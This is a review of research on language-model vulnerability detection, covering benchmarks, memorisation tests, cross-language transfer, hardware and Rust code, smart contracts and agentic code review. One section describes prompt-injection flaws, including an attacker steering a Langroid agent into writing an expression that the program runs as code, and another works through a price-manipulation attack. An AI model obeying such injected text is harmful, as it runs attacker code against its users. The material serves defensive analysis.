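LineVul trained on Devign (first row) flagged almost every function, so it found every vulnerability but got no pairs right. Its F1 was 3.93, and the prompted models scored about the same. ReVeal did best, but only 5.25% of its alarms were correct, and judging by its percentages, it could process only 131 of the 263 flawed functions. The best prompted model got about 15 pairs right.

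Other results in the study suggest that these scores depend more on the project the code comes from than on how new the flaws are. LineVul trained on BigVul had an F1 of 91 on BigVul's own test split, but 1.9 on Devign and zero on Juliet, both of which are older than BigVul. The two halves of VentiVul are equally new, yet this detector found 76% of the Chromium vulnerabilities and none of the Linux ones. When Lu and Lagaisse trained LineVul on another dataset, ICVul, it found 50% of the Chromium vulnerabilities and 96% of the Linux ones.

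The prompted models may also have done badly for reasons unrelated to the age of the flaws. Each saw one function at a time, with Qwen3's reasoning mode switched off and answers capped at 384 tokens. Lu and Lagaisse did not test them on older Linux and Chromium flaws in the same format, so the study does not measure whether they do worse on newer ones. Other teams that compared old flaws with new ones found little change, as with the kernel models in CWE-Trace and the 31 recent pairs in the VULPO test.

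### What a cutoff test can detect

Szolnoki and Antal (2026) collected about 30,600 Java methods in *JavaVulBench* and recorded when each related vulnerability became public, so their test set for later vulnerabilities can be divided at each model's training cutoff. They ran the prompted models on a sample of 200 methods to save money. The table shows F1 for the four models they describe as the strongest.

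| Model | Training cutoff | Share of test set after cutoff | F1, whole sample | F1, after cutoff only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 88% | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | June 2024 | 68% | 0.296 | 0.323 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | July 2024 | 56% | 0.302 | 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | March 2025 | 41% | 0.444 | 0.480 |

Szolnoki and Antal write that all four models scored higher on the newer part, but in their table DeepSeek-V3 scored slightly lower. All the changes are small, and so are the samples. If the sample resembles the whole collection, Claude Sonnet 4's newer part has about 80 methods, of which perhaps 14 are flawed, so changing one or two answers would move its F1 by several points. But a model that relied heavily on memorized vulnerabilities should have done clearly worse on the newer part, and none did.

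A cutoff test, which uses flaws disclosed after a model's training data ends, can detect only whether the model relies on recalling public reports of flaws. A model trained on such a report can recognise the function and recall the answer, which it can't do for a flaw that nobody had reported yet. But the code may be much older than the report. A kernel function with a flaw disclosed in June 2025 may have been public since 2012, so the training data may include many copies of it and thousands of similar functions, without the information that it was flawed. An in-house COBOL program from 1985 is older than any cutoff but may resemble nothing in the training data.

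Rewriting the code is a more direct test for memorisation. *RustMizan* (2026), a benchmark of 42 memory-safety vulnerabilities in Rust, includes a tool that renames variables, changes loops and reformats the code without altering what it does. If a model relies on remembering the text rather than reasoning about the code, its score should drop after the rewrite. *RustMizan* reports no clear drop for four recent models, though one of them named CVE numbers from memory in its logs. Fine-tuning open models on the original benchmark inflated their scores for finding the flawed lines, and the rewrites removed much of that gain, which shows that the method can detect memorisation.

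### Unseen projects and other languages

Szolnoki and Antal also split their data so that no project appears in both the training and test sets, which comes closer to testing models on unfamiliar code. In another split, they trained on vulnerabilities from before 2023 and tested on those from July 2023 onwards. A further split holds out whole families of weakness types. The table shows F1 for small models they fine-tuned.

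| Test split | UniXcoder | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.446 | 0.422 | 0.343 | 0.341 |
| New projects | 0.298 | 0.000 | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Later dates | 0.171 | 0.000 | 0.097 | 0.335 |
| New weakness families | 0.345 | 0.118 | 0.159 | – |

Every model did worse on new projects than on a random split, and CodeBERT labeled every method safe. UniXcoder's performance dropped less on unseen weakness families than on unseen projects, which is a little surprising because much of the argument for prompting is about weakness types. The test sets differ in size and probably in their share of flawed methods, so small differences between rows mean little.

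Prompted models did better than fine-tuned ones on the new projects, with F1 scores of 0.419 for GPT-4o and 0.416 for Claude Sonnet 4. However, the prompted models were tested on 200 methods and the fine-tuned ones on 4,167, and Szolnoki and Antal warn against ranking the two groups together. Claude's lead over UniXcoder was smaller on a correlation measure that accounts for both false positives and false negatives, at 0.280 to 0.215. The results slightly favour prompting on unfamiliar projects, though the fine-tuned models are much smaller than the prompted ones.

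One might expect models to do best in the languages with the most public code. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities* (Shu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested models in seven languages, using roughly equal numbers of vulnerable and fixed functions. The best set-up was GPT-4o, fine-tuned on 16,126 functions and given three retrieved examples in each prompt.

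| Language | Training functions | Test functions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 2,323 | 292 | 0.81 |
| C++ | 1,432 | 181 | 0.79 |
| C | 2,444 | 307 | 0.76 |
| C# | 341 | 44 | 0.73 |
| Java | 2,587 | 325 | 0.72 |
| JavaScript | 4,374 | 548 | 0.66 |
| Python | 2,625 | 329 | 0.66 |

Neither a language's popularity nor its number of training examples predicts accuracy. JavaScript had the most examples and ranked second to last. C# had by far the fewest and ranked in the middle, though with 44 test functions its true accuracy could easily be ten points higher or lower. The typical flaws differ between languages, which may matter more. But all seven languages are widely used, so the study doesn't test languages that are scarce in the training data.

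The overall accuracy of 0.72 is also somewhat suspect. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o scored 0.50 with or without examples. Fine-tuning alone raised its score to 0.59, and adding retrieved examples raised it to 0.72. But retrieved examples lowered the scores of two models that weren't fine-tuned, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-Coder, to 0.36 and 0.39. Scores that far below 0.50 on a balanced set of about 2,000 functions can't be bad luck, so something in the examples must have led those models to the wrong answers.

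A likely cause is how Shu and colleagues split the data. They divided the functions at random within each language and don't mention keeping the versions from before and after a fix together. For many test functions, the most similar training function is then probably the other version, which has the opposite label. A model that copies that label gets the answer wrong, but a better model can compare the two versions and work out which is which, without having to find a flaw in code that hasn't been fixed yet. If this is what happened, the accuracies in the table are too high for all seven languages.

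Shu and colleagues then tested the fine-tuned GPT-4o on vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025, after its training cutoff. With retrieved examples it judged 79% of functions correctly, slightly more than on the original test, and they conclude that it isn't just repeating memorised patterns. Without examples it judged 55% correctly. They also tested whether it could identify the faulty lines in a flawed function. With retrieved examples, F1 on this task fell from 0.664 on the original test to 0.345 on the newer flaws. The examples had raised F1 by 21 points on the original test, but they raised it by less than one point on the newer flaws. The model therefore seems more likely to depend on code very similar to the test code than to have learned to find flaws.

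### Fine-tuning in one language and testing in another

A team with no labelled examples in the programming language it uses might fine-tune a model on C and hope that the training transfers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on C and C++ programs from the Juliet suite and tested it on 2,740 Java programs, 1,325 of them safe.

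| Training | Flawed Java programs flagged | Safe Java programs flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 83.0% | 76.3% | 0.653 |
| About 3,100 examples | 94.8% | 86.6% | 0.688 |
| About 70,700 examples, two passes | 100% | 100% | 0.681 |

More training made the model flag both safe and flawed programs more often, until it flagged every program, and this was barely visible in the F1 scores. On Python, the smaller round of training raised the false positive rate from 70.3% to 85.8%. The prompted model also did poorly. On Java, it flagged flawed programs only seven percentage points more often than safe ones. The study's second model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged nearly every safe program before any training.

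The zero-shot false alarm rate depended heavily on the weakness type. Qwen flagged all the safe Java programs in the command injection group and 99% of those in the SQL injection group. It flagged none of the safe programs in the insecure cookie group, but it also missed 33 of the 36 real flaws there. For weak random numbers (CWE-330), it flagged 61% of safe programs in Java and 5% in Python. Fine-tuning on C raised the Python figure to 56%. An average false positive rate across unfamiliar languages would hide most of this variation.

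Chen and colleagues think that fine-tuning taught the model to react to the names and idioms of C code. To test this, they gave the model trained on 3,100 examples the same Java programs as syntax trees, a format that keeps the names but places them in a deeply nested structure. It then flagged 58% of safe programs and 72% of flawed ones. The gap grew from 8 points to 14, so the change wasn't only in how readily the model flagged programs. The untrained model and a model trained on syntax trees both flagged nearly everything in this format.

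This is the clearest evidence in favour of prompting on unfamiliar code, since it compares the same model with and without fine-tuning on the same programs. But the training and test programs were all artificial, and they were in different languages. Fine-tuning a model on real C code might transfer better to Java, or at least reduce its performance there less.

### Rust and hardware code

*RustMizan* tested GPT 5.4, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as agents that could read files, compile the code and run commands. Its benchmark has 173 programs, built from the 42 vulnerabilities at three sizes (the whole package, one file or one function). The models judged 56% to 65% of the programs correctly. Answering "vulnerable" every time would score 55%, because 95 of the programs are vulnerable.

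The models had an F1 of about 20% for finding the flawed lines, but did much better when they saw only the flawed function and the code it needs to compile. Misleading comments and names lowered the line score by about 27%, so the models relied on them. An Opus model from Anthropic reached about 40% on the vulnerable programs, compared with 24% to 30% for the first four models, so part of the difficulty is going away with newer models. The benchmark has no matching C programs, so it is unclear how much of the remaining difficulty is due to Rust.

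Language models can also help find flaws in Rust code without judging for themselves whether it is vulnerable. In *Symbolic Execution Meets Multi-LLM Orchestration* (2026), the models write the wrapper code that lets KLEE, a tool that explores many paths through a program, run on incomplete snippets. The system reported errors in 26 of 31 files with known vulnerabilities, compared with 11 for Clippy, Rust's standard code checker. All 31 files were vulnerable, so the test can't measure false alarms.

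Chip designers write in languages such as Verilog, which describe circuits rather than a sequence of steps, and the CWE list has a separate section for hardware. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SecRTL-Bench*, planted 413 hardware flaws of 31 types in real open-source designs and kept only those that caused a security failure in simulation. They gave nine current models each design and a description of its normal behaviour, and tested them with and without a searchable collection of hardware weakness descriptions. The table shows three of the nine.

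| Model | Flawed designs flagged | Naming the type | Finding the lines (F1) | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, without descriptions | 78.7% | 19.0 | 54.8 | 75.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, with descriptions | 73.9% | 49.1 | 51.2 | 70.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, without descriptions | 67.1% | 14.6 | 35.0 | 54.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, with descriptions | 69.3% | 36.3 | 36.1 | 60.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, without descriptions | 83.5% | 3.5 | 10.9 | 29.9% |
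| Claude Opus 5.5, with descriptions | 90.9% | 14.9 | 4.6 | 25.7% |

Each model could name up to five types per design. It earned 100 points if the first was right, 50 if the second was, and so on down to 20 for the fifth, or no points if none was right.

The descriptions raised the score for naming flaw types for all nine models, by 19 points on average, but only four models got better at both finding the flawed lines and repairing them. On this unfamiliar kind of code, definitions in the prompt often taught models the names of the flaws and not much else. Gemini could repair most of these flaws but rarely named them correctly, so low naming scores don't prove that a model can't detect the flaw.

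Opus flagged more of the flawed designs than any other model but was among the worst at finding the flawed lines, so it may simply have flagged most designs. Peng, Guo and colleagues also ran the models on 270 clean designs, but their published detection rates appear to count only the flawed ones. Some of the difficulty comes from the small size of the flaws rather than from the language, since the average design has 3,760 lines and most of the planted flaws change just one.

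The survey *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (2026) describes VeriCWEty, a trained detector for hardware code. It feeds code through a model fine-tuned on Verilog and trains a small classifier on that model's internal representation. VeriCWEty reached 89% precision on critical flaws. Its training labels came from a majority vote of frontier models, so it learned from prompted ones. If its test labels came from the same vote, the 89% measures agreement with those models. Either way, the figure isn't comparable with the scores on SecRTL-Bench.

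### The claim about domain-specific code

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring the general claim in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*. They gave 13 models functions from real C projects, along with the definitions and called functions needed to understand them. They report the best F1 that any model reached for each of the ten Pillars of the CWE hierarchy. The best score was about 0.7 for flaws with simple, fixed patterns, such as integer overflow. It was 0.605 for improper access control (CWE-284) and improper neutralisation (CWE-707), which they describe as tied to complex applications, and 0.40 to 0.56 for four Pillars they call rare.

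The table shows these gaps, but they rest on 10 to 50 pairs per Pillar, with 10 each for the two lowest-volume Pillars. One of the "rare" Pillars makes up 7% of the real-world data, slightly more than access control, which is classed as common. More importantly, the groups are kinds of flaw, not kinds of software. Li, Xu and colleagues mention "domain-specific knowledge gaps" as a reason people use retrieval, but don't measure these gaps.

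Unfamiliar code can mislead a model. For example, a function in one project requests memory through `erealloc`, a helper written for that project. The standard C function `realloc` returns a null pointer when it fails, and code that uses the pointer without checking it will crash. `erealloc` ends the program instead, so no check is necessary. GPT-4o, which saw only the calling function, assumed the standard behaviour and reported a flaw in code that was already fixed. The mistake was reasonable, and a human reviewer from outside the project would probably have made it too.

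If most errors on specialised code are like this one, the model needs to be shown the helper, which fine-tuning on public code can't supply. DeepSeek-R1 reached 67% accuracy when given the surrounding code, whereas most models got 50% to 55% on the function alone. But the 67% was also scored more leniently. If a model flagged patched code for an unrelated reason, Li, Xu and colleagues told it to ignore that suspicion and try again, for up to four rounds. Their summary figures don't separate the effect of the context from the effect of the retries.

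None of the public benchmarks here contains private company code, and Lu and Lagaisse warn that their own results may not carry over to it. The only direct comparison is between two production lines at Huawei. iCodeReviewer struggled on one of them, but the tool it replaced also did much worse there, so that line's code may be hard for any tool, or its developers may be harder to please. A company could find out which by planting the same known flaws in both code bases and counting how many each tool catches, with and without the definitions of the in-house functions.

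## Newly emerging weakness types: programs that call language models, and smart contracts

Leaving a weakness type out of the training labels only simulates a new type, because a general model was pretrained on many explanations of known types such as use after free. Flaws that were new when people discovered them make a fairer test. In recent years, such flaws have appeared in programs that act on a language model's output and in programs that manage money on blockchains.

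### What changes when a program acts on a model's output

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) separates flaws that a language model's action triggers from ordinary flaws in AI software. In one of its examples, an attacker can persuade an agent built with the Langroid framework to write a malicious expression in a query plan, which the program then evaluates as code. A malicious model file for the Transformers library can also run an attacker's code, but this is an ordinary flaw, unsafe deserialization (CWE-502), because the code runs while the program loads the file, before the model has produced anything.

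Security tools find injection flaws by reading a program's code to trace untrusted text from where it enters to a "sink", an operation such as a shell command or database query. When the text passes through a language model, there is no code to read for that step, and the model may copy the text, reword it, reduce it to yes or no, or ignore it. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the widely used tools CodeQL and Semgrep never treat a model's answer as untrusted, so they stop tracing the text there.

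Whether the flaw exists can also depend on which model the program calls, so a reviewer can't always tell from the program alone. Xu and colleagues tried to reproduce the closed prompt-injection vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only six still worked, and the team credits the models' safety training for stopping the rest.

Existing weakness types mostly record where the damage happens. Ma and colleagues found 41 flaws that a model's action triggers, and four types cover 65.9% of them (27 flaws): code injection (CWE-94), SQL injection (CWE-89), command injection (CWE-77) and the broader injection type CWE-74. The same labels fit a program that runs text from a web form, so a search for CWE-94 examples returns both kinds mixed together. The newer CWE-1427 covers untrusted text going into a prompt, but not what the program does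 with the answer. Ma and colleagues therefore sorted the flaws by how the program uses the model's output:

| Use of the model's output | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Runs it as code or an expression | 20 |
| Runs it as a database query | 7 |
| Lets it choose tools or their arguments | 7 |
| Displays it as web content | 4 |
| Parses it or passes it to a handler | 3 |

Five researchers had to read 2,888 vulnerability records from AI software to find these 41 cases. They left out doubtful ones, so the true number is probably somewhat higher. Even so, the smaller groups are far too small to split into training and test data.

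### Detecting flaws that run through a model

Ma and colleagues tested whether agents could repair flaws rather than detect them. The agents fixed only about a quarter of the flaws, even with a written description of each one.

Xu and colleagues did test detection. They took 62 Python files that call a language model and contain a dangerous sink. They then formed 353 pairs, each joining one input to the prompt with one sink. Three reviewers judged whether an attacker who controlled the input could influence what reached the sink, and the answer was yes for 110 pairs. Four prompted models answered the same question from the source code, the prompt, a sample output and the location of the sink. The team's own system, PRISM, splits the question into two steps:

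1. Three models describe what happened to the input, using 25 written labels such as "fragment copy" and "binary decision", and a majority decides. If all the labels mean that the input left no trace in the output, PRISM answers no.
2. Otherwise, a model sees only the source code and the sink, and judges whether the output reaches the sink.

| Model | Precision, one question | Recall, one question | F1, one question | Precision, PRISM | Recall, PRISM | F1, PRISM |
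|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.4% | 39.1% | 50.0% | 72.5% | 93.6% | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.1% | 44.5% | 53.8% | 72.8% | 90.0% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 58.1% | 68.2% | 62.8% | 69.7% | 90.0% | 78.6% |
| Qwen 3.7+ | 69.6% | 53.9% | 60.8% | 73.5% | 88.2% | 80.2% |

Flagging every pair would score an F1 of 47.5%, and GPT-5.5 scored only a little higher when asked the single question. Most of PRISM's gain came from higher recall, which the labels can't raise because they can only change an answer to "no". The gain in recall must have come from the second step, in which the model no longer has to guess what another model would do with the input. Asking only that narrower question might work nearly as well without labels, but the team doesn't report testing this.

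*Sightline* (2026), a later analysis of real programs that call models, found that only 12% to 14% of prompt inputs fail to reach the output. The hard part is therefore often the ordinary code that handles the model's answer, and general models have seen plenty of such code. The test is still easier than a review, because each pair already identifies the input and the sink.

Neither team tested a fine-tuned detector, and there seems to be no published comparison of prompting with fine-tuning for these flaws. Forty-one examples alone are too few for fine-tuning, though training on older injection flaws might help.

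### Writing a smart contract flaw as a scenario and a property

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves money according to fixed rules. Anyone can call its public functions, and its owners often can't change it after release. Many of the most costly flaws are mistakes in the business logic.

Price manipulation is a good example. Suppose a trading pool holds 100 A tokens and 100 B tokens. Many pools keep the product of the two amounts fixed, here at 10,000, and price A at the amount of B divided by the amount of A, here 1. If an attacker pays in 900 B, the pool releases 90 A to keep the product fixed. It then holds 1,000 B and 10 A, so its price for A rises to 1,000/10 = 100 B. If a lending contract uses this price and lends up to 75% of a deposit's value, the attacker can deposit the 90 A, borrow 6,750 B and never repay it. The lending contract's arithmetic is correct,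 but it relies on a price that a customer can move.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *GPTScan*, described ten such flaws in a form that a model could match against code. Each description has a scenario, which is the job the function does, and a property, which is what makes it unsafe. For price manipulation, the scenario is that the code calculates the value of a pool token, and the property is that the calculation uses the pool's current reserves or exchange rate. GPTScan works in four steps:

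1. A conventional program discards functions that outsiders can't reach or that lack relevant words, such as "price" and "liquidity".
2. GPT-3.5 answers yes or no to the scenarios for each remaining function.
3. For each match, it answers yes or no to the scenario and property together.
4. It names the variables or statements involved, and a conventional analysis checks the claim, for example by testing whether the price really depends on the reserves.

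The last step compensates for a weakness of GPT-3.5, which struggled to judge whether one statement came before another. The model could flag a patched function even though the patch had put two statements in the right order. An ordinary program can check the order by comparing the statements' positions. On one dataset, this check cut the number of flagged functions from 647 to 221 and lost only three real flaws.

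The scores are now history, since GPT-3.5 is several generations old. GPTScan found 40 of 48 flaws in large audited projects, with a precision of 57%, and 10 of 14 in attacked token projects, with a precision of 91%. Sun and colleagues don't report precision or recall by flaw type, but they do count the errors:

| Flaw type | What goes wrong | False alarms | Missed flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price manipulation through a pool | The contract trusts a price that an attacker can move | 15 | 4 |
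| Unauthorized transfer | It moves someone's tokens without checking permission | 11 | 1 |
| Risky first deposit | The first depositor gets all the shares and can distort their price | 5 | 3 |
| Slippage | A trade has no minimum acceptable price | 5 | 2 |
| Wrong interest rate order | It updates interest and balances in the wrong order | 4 | 0 |
| Approval not cleared | Permission to move a token outlasts the transfer | 3 | 0 |
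| Wrong checkpoint order | It records a user's balance at the wrong moment | 1 | 0 |
| Front running | An attacker gets in ahead of another user's transaction | 0 | 2 |

Twelve of the 14 flaws in the attacked projects allowed price manipulation. GPTScan found between eight and ten of those twelve. A commercial scanner with fixed patterns found seven, and its makers had taken some of the patterns from the same attacks.

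Later systems mostly still match code to a written description. *PropertyGPT* (2024) retrieves human-written rules for similar contracts, has a model adapt them to the new one, and runs a formal prover on the result. *Detecting State Manipulation Vulnerabilities in Smart Contracts Using LLM and Static Analysis* (2025) gives the model the price calculation and a graph of the variables it depends on.

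### What happens to flaws outside the list

In *LogicScan*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran GPTScan on a wider set of logic flaws. Their team includes GPTScan's first author, Yuqiang Sun, so mishandling of the tool is unlikely to explain its results.

| System | Recall, attacked contracts | Precision, attacked contracts | Recall, audited projects | Precision, audited projects | False alarms, 200 top contracts |
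|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTScan | 26.7% | 53.3% | 17.9% | 57.1% | 12 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted directly | 61.4% | 18.3% | 44.8% | 18.4% | 40 |
| LogicScan | 94.3% | 77.6% | 82.8% | 66.5% | 18 |

On audited projects, GPTScan's recall fell from 83% in its own study to 18%. Part of the drop probably comes from a different way of counting, because Gao and colleagues score individual functions. But the most obvious change is that GPTScan looks for ten types of flaw and the new test contains others. Its precision stayed the same, as one would expect of a tool that reports only the flaws on its list. Two of the recall figures are a little too high because their counts leave out some flaws. With all flaws included, GPTScan's recall on attacked contracts would be 22.9%, and GPT-5.2's recall on audited projects would be 38.8%.

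LogicScan compares new code with established contracts instead of a list of flaws. It collects 43,749 long-lived, heavily used contracts and extracts the checks that each function makes before it acts. For a new function, it retrieves up to five functions that do a similar job, keeps the checks that most of them share, and asks a model whether the new function lacks any. In the 2023 attack on Euler Finance, which cost about $197 million, a function let users give away their collateral without checking whether they could still cover their debts. Other lending contracts make that check whenever collateral leaves an account, so LogicScan could flag the omission even if nobody had described this type of flaw.

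LogicScan can only find mistakes that most other contracts avoid. Gao and colleagues say that it can't find flaws like the one in Balancer, where an attacker repeated a tiny rounding error until it added up to a profit. No single function involved in that flaw lacks a common check. Unusual but safe designs caused 38 of LogicScan's 75 false alarms. The paper doesn't describe any step to keep repaired versions of the tested contracts out of the reference collection, so some of the recall may come from comparing a flawed contract with its own fix.

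### Fine-tuned rivals and newer agents

*DeFiScope* (Zhong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful comparison with fine-tuning, although it looks for past attacks in blockchain transactions. A model extracts the price formula from the contract's code and infers which way the price moved. The system then compares the sequence of trades with eight attack patterns drawn from past cases.

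Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on 1,000 simulated trades, all in one pool with the standard constant-product formula. Fine-tuning raised the number of real attacks GPT-3.5 caught from 58 to 76 out of 95. On contracts with their own price formulas, its success rate rose from 60% to 93.3%, and GPT-4o's rose from 86.7% to 96.7%. These percentages fit a set of 30 attacks, in which case GPT-4o caught three more. Zhong and colleagues say fine-tuning mainly made the model follow the prescribed steps, which newer models may do without training. Still, the training needed no examples of attacks, and it helped with price formulas it hadn't included.

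Boi and Esposito (2025), in *Prompt Engineering vs. Fine-Tuning for LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection in Solana and Algorand*, compared the two methods directly on contracts for two less common blockchains. Average accuracy for their two small models ranged from 0.50 to 0.65, and neither method won consistently:

| Blockchain and model | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solana, DeepSeek 14B | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
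| Solana, Llama 3 8B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Algorand, DeepSeek 14B | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Algorand, Llama 3 8B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Boi and Esposito's test supports few conclusions because they wrote the smart contracts themselves, with as few as ten per flaw type, and don't say how they separated training contracts from test contracts. They also left out price manipulation and logic errors, the flaws people most want language models to find.

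Recent tests of agents include those flaws but no fine-tuned models for comparison. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 541 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2026, and 23% of the cases were price manipulation. The agents had to find the flawed function and choose among five broad types. GPT-5.5 did best, with a score of 37.5%. It found the function in 50.8% of cases and named the type correctly in 56.4%, compared with 32% for always answering "accounting error". Every contract had a flaw, so the score doesn't measure false alarms.

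### Described and undescribed types

Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, tested agents on 22 attacks that happened after the release of every model in the study. The best agent detected 65% of the flaws. All or nearly all of the agents caught six of the flaws, and the researchers say that agents reliably catch well-known patterns, such as missing access checks. An attack that happened after a model's release can still be of an old type, as with the 81 previously unknown attacks that DeFiScope found, which were all price manipulation.

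Most of these systems therefore need someone to notice a new kind of flaw and describe it before any model runs. Five researchers did this for flaws that run through language models, Sun and colleagues broke down ten contract flaws by hand, and Huawei's developers do it whenever they add an expert prompt. A team can then put the description in a prompt or, as Li and Bui's team did, generate training data from it.

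Without a description, neither approach is possible, which leaves comparing code with its neighbours, as LogicScan does, or asking a strong model an open question and sorting through the answers. GPT-5.2 had a precision of 18% on logic flaws, so about four in five of its reports were wrong. Even its correct reports may be weaker evidence of its ability than they seem, because many of those attacks were public before it was trained.

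It is hard to measure how well models find weakness types that nobody has described yet, because a test needs labels and somebody has to understand a flaw before labelling it. A team could save the reports that today's models write in answer to open-ended questions, then check in a few years whether any of them matches a type that had no name when the report was written. Treating the date of a CWE entry as the date a type was first described would be misleading. For example, a LangChain flaw that Ma and colleagues discuss has a CVE number from 2023, but MITRE didn't add CWE-1427 until November 2024. A model whose training data ended between those dates could have read about the problem before it had an entry.

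## Agents reviewing real code changes

By late 2026, several groups had tested general language models as code-review agents that read a proposed change, search the repository and report the flaws they find. They did not fine-tune any of the models, and in most tests they did not tell the agent which flaw the code contained.

The largest of these tests is SecPRBench, which Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* It has 265 changes from nine widely used C, C++ and Rust projects, including Firefox, OpenSSL and V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. Each change introduced a real vulnerability or, in seven cases, failed to remove one.

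### How SecPRBench builds and scores its cases

Security records usually name the commit that fixed a flaw, so many benchmarks create a "vulnerable change" by reversing the fix. That probably makes the task easier, because the reversed fix consists mostly of lines related to the flaw. Yang and colleagues wanted the original change that introduced the flaw, which may also add a whole feature.

Finding the commit that introduced a flaw is hard. *VICBench* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested two tools that trace a fix back to that commit, and their F1 scores were only 33% and 40%. In one case, the Java library pac4j had accepted unsigned login tokens since 2016. Its developers moved the code to a new file in 2018, and both tools wrongly traced the flaw to that move.

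Yang and colleagues had an agent propose the commit that introduced each flaw, then checked its answer. They ran an input that triggers the flaw on three versions of the program: before the commit, after it, and after it with the later fix added. They generally accepted a case only if the failure appeared in the second version alone. Mechanical checks, mostly of this kind, settled 217 cases. Human reviewers settled the other 48, including flaws that depend on timing and the seven attempted repairs that left the flaw in place. In one of those repairs, SQLite's developers added a size check for 30 bytes where the code needed 46.

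The model gets the change, its commit message and the repository without its version history. A finding counts only if it explains the root cause: what triggers the flaw, which operation becomes unsafe and which condition the code violates. In one case from Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code, a change made a function expect a table's position among only the tables that the module defines. An unchanged caller still passed the table's position among all tables, including imported ones, so the function could act on the wrong table. A general warning about bounds at that call does not count.

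Claude Opus 5.5 judges the answers in three steps:

1. It writes three to six conditions that separate the flaw from similar bugs nearby.
2. It checks whether any finding meets them.
3. It checks that the flaw is really present in the code under review.

A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with Opus on 96.9% of the reports that contained findings. The team checked 25 of the disagreements by hand and found Opus correct in 21. Opus was also one of the models tested, but using it as judge instead of Sonnet changed only seven of Opus's own results, four in its favour and three against.

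### What the models found

The table shows the eight models' recall, overall and on the two largest classes of flaw, which have 125 and 86 cases.

| Model | Recall, all flaws | Recall, memory safety | Recall, logic errors | Findings per review | Estimated cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 84.0% | 69.8% | 3.1 | $3.20 |
| GPT-6 sol | 76.2% | 82.4% | 67.4% | 3.1 | $0.60 |
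| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | 85.6% | 62.8% | 3.6 | $4.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 85.6% | 61.6% | 2.6 | $0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | 68.8% | 44.2% | 2.2 | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 55.8% | 69.6% | 43.0% | 1.7 | $0.74 |
| GPT-6 luna | 55.5% | 68.8% | 44.2% | 1.6 | $0.02 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 40.0% | 18.6% | 2.2 | $3.33 |

The top four models are statistically tied. They outperform the rest mainly on flaws that only one to three of the other models found. They found 48% to 57% of these flaws, compared with 10% to 19% for Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 sol and GPT-6 luna, and 5% for MiniMax M3.

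Progress between versions is fast. With the same tools and settings, GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 sol had missed, and failed to find only four that the older model had caught. Its recall was 34 points higher on integer overflows and 24 points higher on logic errors. This gain came without new security prompts and is larger than most of the gains from prompt content in the earlier experiments.

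Recall averaged 73% on memory-safety flaws and 52% on logic errors. About a third of the logic errors are in V8, where the models did worst, but every model also did worse on logic errors than on memory-safety flaws outside V8. A memory-safety flaw breaks a rule that applies to every C program, while finding a logic error usually requires knowing what the program is supposed to do.

All eight models missed 23 of the flaws, 13 of which are logic errors. If the models' misses were independent, the expected number of flaws missed by all eight would be less than one. Some of these flaws may be very hard to find, but the judge's criteria may also be too strict for some of them.

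In 68% of the misses, the model flagged a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. One nine-line change to curl, a widely used file-transfer program, left a pointer to memory that the program could free too early. All eight models flagged that file. Four reported a memory leak, and the three GPT models labeled the line a logic bug. A test that scored only "vulnerable" or "safe", as most of the older ones did, would have counted these answers as correct. Recall was 70% when the cause was in one file and 39% when it was spread over five or more.

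Five of the models have documented training cutoffs within the period when the flaws were fixed. Four of them did 6 to 10 points worse on flaws fixed after their cutoff, and GPT-6 sol did 3 points better. None of these differences is statistically clear after adjusting for the mix of projects and flaw types. The results can't rule out a modest benefit from memorised reports, but most of the recall doesn't depend on them.

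### Two security harnesses

A harness is the program that gives a model its tools and instructions and runs it step by step. Yang and colleagues compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's general coding harnesses with a security-focused harness from each company, keeping the model the same.

| Set-up | Recall | Findings per review | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 sol, general harness | 55.8% | 1.7 | $0.74 (mean) |
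| GPT-5.6 sol, Codex Security | 47.5% | 1.2 | $3.74 (mean) |
| Opus 5.5, general harness | 73.8% | 2.5 | $0.35 (median) |
| Opus 5.5, Defending Code harness | 81.5% | 8.4 | $3.65 (median) |

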